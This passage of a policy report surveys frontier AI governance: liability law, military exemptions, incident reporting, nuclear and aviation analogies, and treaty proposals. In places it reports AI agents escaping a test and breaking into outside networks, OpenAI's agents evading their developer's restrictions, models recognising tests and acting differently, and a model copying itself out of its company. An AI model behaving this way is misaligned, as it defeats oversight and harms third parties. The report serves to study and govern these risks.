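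It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers the test. If it does, the company reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. China's and South Korea's rules don't apply to a test in California.

The international texts don't help much. Under Article 25 of the Council of Europe treaty, parties would exchange useful information about AI risks "as appropriate", but neither Kenya nor the United States is a party. The American incident channel with China serves only those two countries. The Call for Control includes a non-binding request that governments share reports of serious incidents, but Kenya signed it and the United States did not. Customary law may oblige a state to warn others of a danger on its territory, as Albania should have done in the Corfu Channel. But that duty depends on what the government knows, and no law required the company to tell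 the US government.

So no one is legally required to warn Kenya. Its government would most likely hear from the payment company, which may not know that an AI agent was responsible. National computer emergency teams often exchange warnings, and a responsible developer would probably contact the victim, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. But a warning is most useful in the first few hours, when operators of other networks with the same weakness can still fix it, and voluntary warnings can't be relied on to arrive that quickly.

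### Who pays for the damage

The Kenyan payment company could sue in California, but its case would be difficult. The state's computer-crime statute requires a defendant to have acted "knowingly". To win a negligence claim, the company would have to prove the developer was careless, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims with this kind of proof. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output unless the company disproved it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and later did so. Even under the directive, victims would have needed to establish fault in most cases.

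The EU's revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and provides some of the help that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product must prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

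The directive gives strong protection to a German patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program, but it would do almost nothing for the Kenyan company. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it never put the product on the market or into service, as is usually the case for a model in testing.

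Two other limits affect frontier models in particular. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a product can be liable for the result. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Even the developers of frontier models often can't explain why a model did something, so courts may hear this defence frequently.

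### Military use

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If a ministry of defence uses a drone-targeting system built on a commercial frontier model, the Act doesn't cover the targeting system, but the model's developer still has its ordinary duties because it also sells the model to civilians. If a contractor trained a model solely for the ministry, the Act wouldn't require anyone to assess it or report incidents to the AI Office.

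The other frontier rules leave similar gaps. South Korea's Act and the Council of Europe treaty exclude defence, and SB 53 doesn't count harm from lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk. Some exclusion is understandable given the need for secrecy and speed, but an agent trained for offensive hacking can escape from a military network as well as from a laboratory, and it may harm civilians in a country that has no conflict with that military.

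International humanitarian law requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever technology they use. Governments disagree about whether weapons that pick their own targets need further rules, but on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks in Geneva, they agreed to start drafting some. According to The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus, so either country could block a treaty.

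The negotiations are about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Even a strong text would probably not cover a frontier model that drafts a target list for an officer to approve, or one that breaks into an enemy's power grid.

### When prevention fails

Most of these laws focus on preventing accidents, and governments are less prepared to respond to one. The World Internet Conference tried to measure this in November 2026. Its researchers checked 24 countries for evidence of 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a law requires companies to report AI incidents, relying mainly on laws, official notices and membership lists up to 31 August 2026. They grouped the facts into 22 indicators and placed each country in a tier for each indicator, from S (highest) to D (lowest). A country in tier S or A has "relatively stable arrangements". The researchers left out military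 AI and gave no country an overall score.

| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Agents' permissions and responsibility for what they do | About a third |
| Warning other countries and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
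| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting or controlling deployment | About a fifth |

The better results should be read with some caution, because tier A can be easy to reach. On the "laws" indicator, a country qualifies if it has a law on labelling synthetic content and has opened one investigation into an AI product, neither of which has much to do with catastrophic risk. The weaker results may be too low, because the researchers recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, and emergency plans are often secret. The contributors also included several Chinese developers, such as Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax. Still, the low figures fit what happened in summer 2026, when governments learned of the break-ins mostly from the companies.

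*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) found the same weakness in companies' safety frameworks. The frameworks set out what a company will do when its model reaches a danger threshold, but not how it will work with others after something goes wrong. One example is a model that copies itself out of the company but can't improve itself. No framework has a clear trigger for this, and a cloud provider, a power company and a government might each wait for the others to act.

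Mengesha argues that companies prepare too little for shared emergencies because everyone benefits from a company's preparation but the company alone bears the cost. Mengesha adds that uncertainty makes this worse, citing experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to cooperate still contributed too little when they didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay. The paper supports its argument with examples from other fields, and it doesn't survey laws or measure how companies behave in a crisis.

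Other fields have dealt with parts of the problem. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time, and the IAEA has a common scale for classifying nuclear events. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios. The plans would be compared to find gaps between them and tested in exercises. A company might lose a bond if it failed to act as promised.

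Such a registry could be useful even if only a few organisations joined, because each would at least know what the others intended to do. Mengesha is probably too hopeful in suggesting that transparency might be enough without a legal commitment. As the paper acknowledges, organisations may file detailed plans that they can't or won't carry out. A company in an emergency also has strong reasons to protect itself first.

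### Whether existing law is enough

Britain and Japan have so far relied largely on existing laws and regulators, and there is a serious case for this approach. Fraud and hacking are crimes whichever tool the criminal uses. Product law avoids the problem with thresholds because it applies to a dangerous device whether or not its software was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A bank supervisor knows far more about payment systems than an AI office and can make a bank stop using an unreliable agent. New laws can also duplicate old ones, and a company that has to satisfy three regulators may spend its effort on paperwork.

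This works well for much of the harm AI does today. If a gang uses a chatbot to write fraudulent messages, the police can charge the gang. If a hospital buys faulty diagnostic software, health regulators can withdraw it and patients can sue. In both cases someone close to the harm can be identified, the damage is limited, and the authorities lose little by acting afterwards.

An escaped agent is a harder case because no person intended the attack, and the sector regulator has authority over the victim but not the developer. After the Hugging Face break-in, California had to rely on public nuisance and consumer-protection claims. A court may accept them, but the lawsuit was filed four months later, too late to make the developer close an open network connection before the test. Open weights are harder still, because police can prosecute an attacker if they can find one, but the developer who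 published the model has probably committed no crime.

Laws that aren't specific to AI may do more than AI law to prevent biological attacks, if governments use them fully. An attacker needs physical materials as well as instructions, so requiring DNA-synthesis companies to screen their orders would offer protection whichever AI model the attacker used. But this screening has been largely voluntary in the United States and Britain, so governments often still need to pass the necessary laws.

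Liability also has a ceiling, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has assets of 10 billion dollars and no insurance, and its testing carries a 1% yearly risk of a disaster that would cost 500 billion:

Expected damage: 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion a year

Expected payment: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year

Even if every victim won in court, the company would expect to pay for only 2% of the damage. It would have a financial reason to spend up to $100 million a year on preventing the disaster, although the risk to everyone else would justify up to $5 billion a year.

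## How the AI rules compare with nuclear and aviation governance

Governments control the dangers of flying and nuclear energy in much the same ways. They agree on standards, license equipment, inspect it, investigate accidents, warn each other, compensate victims and punish breaches. The rules for frontier AI include some version of most of these measures, but nearly all of those versions apply only within one country or the EU.

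| Function | Nuclear or aviation model | Nearest AI equivalent | How far it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | ICAO's technical annexes | The EU's code of practice | Voluntary and European; each company sets its own danger thresholds |
| Licensing | Type certificates and reactor licences | China's filing system | Covers public chatbots only, and mainly tests content |
| Inspection | IAEA safeguards visits, ICAO audits | The AI Office's power to evaluate models | Access to the model and its code, but no international inspectors |
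| Accident investigation | Inquiries under Annex 13 | None | Companies investigate themselves, or authorities look for someone to penalise |
| Warning other states | The Early Notification Convention | The US–China incident channel | Serves two countries |
| Liability | The plant operator pays, without proof of fault | The EU's product liability rules | Exclude most business losses and models that never went on sale |
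| Penalties | Bans on airlines, UN sanctions | EU fines and orders to withdraw a model | Work only through a company's European business; no fines so far |

### Standards, licences and inspections

The IAEA has set a numerical threshold for danger, 8 kg of plutonium, which all its inspectors use. No international body has set a threshold for any AI capability, and two companies can both follow the EU's code and stop at different points. The International Organization for Standardization has a joint committee on AI but works through one national member per country. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a suggestion that government AI safety institutes write standards themselves. The institutes could work faster, though other countries might see them as less legitimate.

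*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI governance must operate at "software speed" and that treaties may be too slow. Even without ratification, a new ICAO standard typically takes two years to adopt, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, suggests that a treaty-based version of the World AI Cooperation Organization proposed by China could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. It cites the IAEA as a precedent. The IAEA had existed for 13 years before a treaty obliged most of its members to accept full inspections, so getting states to accept inspections would be harder than creating the organisation.

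AI rules are furthest behind on licensing. An airliner or a reactor can't enter service until a national regulator approves it, and the regulator can refuse. The United States took a small step towards this in June 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to design a scheme giving the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. That is about as long as the EU's code suggests for outside testing. But the scheme is voluntary, so a developer that expects unfavourable findings can decline to take part.

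The EU's AI Office inspects more like the American FAA than like the IAEA. The FAA assesses foreign governments and the AI Office assesses foreign companies, but both use access to a large market as leverage. AI has no equivalent of ICAO's audits, in which outsiders check the regulators. For example, no one is responsible for checking whether California's Office of Emergency Services has staff who can understand the summaries that developers send it.

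### Accidents, warnings and compensation

If aviation rules had applied to the incident involving OpenAI's agents, investigators would have had to send other governments a preliminary report by mid-August 2026. Instead, OpenAI wrote its own technical report, and the authorities opened inquiries that could each end in a penalty. A company facing such inquiries has good reason to disclose as little as the law allows. Aviation investigators get more cooperation partly because they leave blame to separate proceedings.

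An AI inquiry of this kind would need a definition of an accident. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a proposal that developers decide in advance which events are reportable. That would make it harder for a company under pressure to explain away near misses, but only if someone other than the developer checks the list.

Even the weak nuclear rule on warnings would improve on the current AI rules, because it requires a state that has an accident to warn its neighbours. Governments have begun to discuss something similar for AI. Brookings lists incident sharing among the main AI subjects at the summit France hosted in summer 2026.

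Hatz cites work that treats the nuclear liability rules as a precedent for catastrophic AI events. Those rules make the operator pay without proof of fault, which would have suited the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was clearly the operator. They would work badly for open-weight models, because the operator is whoever runs the model, and that may be a criminal with no money or insurance. Insurers would also have little accident history to set prices from, though they had hardly any for reactors in the 1950s and got around the problem by sharing the risk in national pools.

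AI law compares well with nuclear and aviation governance only on penalties. The European Commission can fine an AI developer, whereas ICAO can't fine an airline and the IAEA can't fine a reactor operator.

### What researchers take from the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, in English only, and checked the reference lists of the works found. Each work had to engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. The works cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

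An "IAEA for AI" draws heavy criticism even from this group. Software changes quickly and is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. After Hiroshima, there was little doubt about what an atomic bomb could do, but experts still disagree about AI's risks. Several works add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Critics outside the group often object to the whole comparison, because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology and AI has uses across the economy.

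Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without a close match. It supplies vocabulary, as when some strategists adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seizing a decisive lead by threatening to attack the AI facilities involved. It also supplies warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a rival would probably read a similar AI proposal the same way. Soviet spies infiltrated the wartime bomb project despite its security, so a developer shouldn't count on having a secret lead that it can use for safety work later.

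This defence is a little too convenient. If the analogy is valuable whether or not it fits, it is hard to see what would count against it. The selection rules also probably excluded some of the comparison's strongest critics, because a work with no nuclear case and no recommendation for AI didn't qualify. Hatz's most practical finding is that the works are fairly optimistic that methods from reactors, aircraft and medicines will carry over to domestic AI regulation with some adaptation.

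### What inspectors can count

Nuclear material accounting compares what came in with what went out, so it may reveal a theft of plutonium. The same method cannot detect the theft of model weights, because copying the file leaves the original in place. Makrehchi makes the related point that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while a model spreads easily once someone has released the weights.

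Chips are a much better match for uranium. A frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips, very few companies can make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". An analysis of nuclear arms control, included in Hatz's review, concluded that AI verification might be no harder than problems inspectors have already handled, provided governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

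AI chips are an imperfect match for nuclear material because they are harder to monitor. They emit no radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to find, and an inspector who finds one learns less from it. The enrichment level of a uranium sample shows roughly how close it is to weapons use, but the same chip can be used to train a dangerous model or forecast the weather.

### Tests that a model can recognise

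Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must show that the structure can bear 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, and that everyone aboard could get out within 90 seconds through half the exits. Regulators in different countries accept these tests and can check them against decades of flights and crashes. Reactor designers also work to numerical goals, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of less than one core-damage event per 10,000 years of operation.

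Nobody can calculate a figure like that for a frontier model. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has said evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score significantly, and testers can't foresee every way a model might cause harm. Results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may not be dangerous, since answering biology questions is very different from helping an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon.

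Models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which an aircraft wing can't do. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. With an AI model, there may be no engineer who programmed the behaviour and no line of code to find. The obvious remedy is still to observe the model in real use, but for a capability such as weapons design, that could mean waiting until harm occurs.

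Models also mistake real situations for simulations. In 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real companies largely because they thought the companies were part of an exercise. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model that behaves badly when it thinks it is in a simulation would have behaved well if it had known the truth, or the reverse.

### Whether rival governments would hold back

When a Norwegian airliner crashes in Brazil, both governments want to know why, and neither benefits if the other's aircraft are unsafe. In AI, the United States and China each want their own developers to lead, and an inspection could reveal to a rival how a model works. According to one study in Hatz's review, American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety depended heavily on trust when the technology was complex, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Another study modelled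 technology races and found that safety spending can raise the risk by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is nevertheless the rational choice for both countries. A toy example shows what that depends on. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 3, a race at 1, and holding back while the other side races at 0. It fears the technology, so it values racing ahead alone at only 2. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, its expected results are:

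Holding back: 3p

Racing: 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

Holding back is better if p, the probability that the other side holds back, is more than one half. Now suppose the government thinks it could win safely and values racing ahead alone at 4. Racing is then worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is always more than the 3p from holding back, so the government races whatever it expects the other side to do.

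By raising p, verification can therefore persuade a government that already fears the technology, but not one that expects to win safely. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Even if they are right, Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on how much to fear the technology. Their "joint guardrails" of November 2026 suggest some shared concern, but neither government has described anything it would let the other inspect.

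### Rules before and after disasters

Governments signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, before mass air travel, and agreed the first nuclear liability conventions before any nuclear accident had affected other countries on the scale of Chernobyl. But they wrote the Additional Protocol only after Iraq had deceived inspectors, and the conventions on accident notification and nuclear safety only after Chernobyl.

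Commercial need explains much of this difference. Airlines couldn't fly abroad without permission to land, and suppliers didn't want to build reactors without a limit on their liability for accidents. When a rule's only purpose was to prevent harm, governments tended not to adopt it until harm had occurred. AI developers can already sell in most of the world without a treaty, so they have no comparable reason to press for one.

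Domestic AI law has come fairly quickly by the standards of nuclear and aviation governance. China's generative AI rules took effect nine months after ChatGPT launched, and the EU adopted its AI Act within two years of the launch. An international agreement has been slower to come. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international legal work. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public and policymakers may respond only to concrete harm, so they recommend starting with compulsory incident reports, which would at least build evidence.

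The time to act after a shock may be short. According to work that Hatz cites, officials between 1944 and 1951 seriously considered proposals for international control of atomic energy that would normally have seemed extreme. Cold War tension, secrecy and worries about sovereignty then eroded support for them.

### A treaty with audits and a power to pause

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty, under which development above a compute threshold could continue only while public auditors were satisfied with its safety. An international network of AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. Earlier proposals for the threshold had ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of ten thousand.

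Suppose the institutes chose 10^25, the same figure as the EU. The company from the earlier examples would cross it about 29 days into its 104-day training run. Public auditors would then test the model at intervals they had approved, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the company's security and risk management. If the auditors judged the model's risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the company pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Unlike some other proposals, it has no exemption allowing an international research laboratory to build what companies may not.

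To catch a developer that tried to avoid all this, governments would rely on several sources:

- cloud companies, which would identify their customers and report how much computing each one used
- customs and financial records of chip sales
- satellite images and electricity use, which can reveal an undeclared data centre
- routine inspections, and others at short notice

Scholefield and colleagues consider financial and customs intelligence the most feasible of these methods. They would add tracking devices inside chips if further research showed that the devices worked.

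Enforcement is weaker because each government is responsible for carrying out the treaty at home, and the listed provisions include no penalty for a government that doesn't. Scholefield and colleagues cite evidence that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and have means of enforcement. They also regard trade as one of the most promising incentives, yet oddly they left trade restrictions out of the treaty.

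The larger objection is that today's tests leave too much to the judgement of the institute deciding whether to pause a model. A cautious institute could find grounds to stop almost any frontier model, while a lenient one could let them all proceed. National loyalty could easily determine how strict an institute is. The most sensitive tests need deep access and security clearance, so an institute might be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Other institutes would have to accept its results, as aviation regulators accepted the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX. Those regulators could at least ground the aircraft in their own airspace, but a government that distrusts a foreign audit has no similar control over a model still in training abroad.

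### A ban on large training runs

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, went much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that AI far smarter than people could well cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would stop progress towards such AI until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

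| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are very low. The example company's data centre performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second. The company would need approval for any training run longer than 42 minutes, and its 104-day run would reach the ban in under three days. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum permitted computation to train. People could keep using existing models.

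Verification depends on finding the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing stocks, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the machines. The size limit is meant to make cheating too slow. An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so at half that speed the largest unmonitored group manages:

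16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 = 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (7.9 × 10^15) = 1.27 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

But the same 16 chips would pass 10^22 operations in about 15 days, so a patient developer could carry out some runs that need approval without inspectors seeing them.

The draft also restricts research, which is its most controversial feature. The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years and escape monitoring altogether. The draft would therefore prohibit work on better general-purpose methods and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work.

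The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts by consensus, and each could veto decisions of its technical body. Enforcement would start with export controls and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a dangerous project, which presumably includes sabotage. The council would also approve inspections of suspected cheating, and if that requires consensus, either of the two countries most likely to build superintelligence could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by protecting each side's right to gather its own intelligence.

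Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal would sacrifice benefits from AI, end the American lead, damage industry and markets, and risk leaking secrets. They also admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. But they argue that an uncontrolled race is worse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Their reasoning is strong for anyone who accepts the 10% figure. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower.

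*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Scher and colleagues offer the ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a weapon early, but armies had many other weapons they could use instead. They accept that the political will doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

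Governments may object most to the inspections. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states instead build AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. This would be far less intrusive if it worked, but other states would still have to check that an agent had such a rule and obeyed it. An agent might not obey, as OpenAI's agents got round restrictions that OpenAI itself had set.

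The draft is also quickly going out of date. It focuses on training because Scher and colleagues hoped to stop development before anyone built a model that could cause a catastrophe in use. They warned that after that point governments would also have to control the running of models, using more invasive measures. Open-weight models that can build complete cyber exploits were already available by late 2026. The largest group of chips the draft leaves unmonitored has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.
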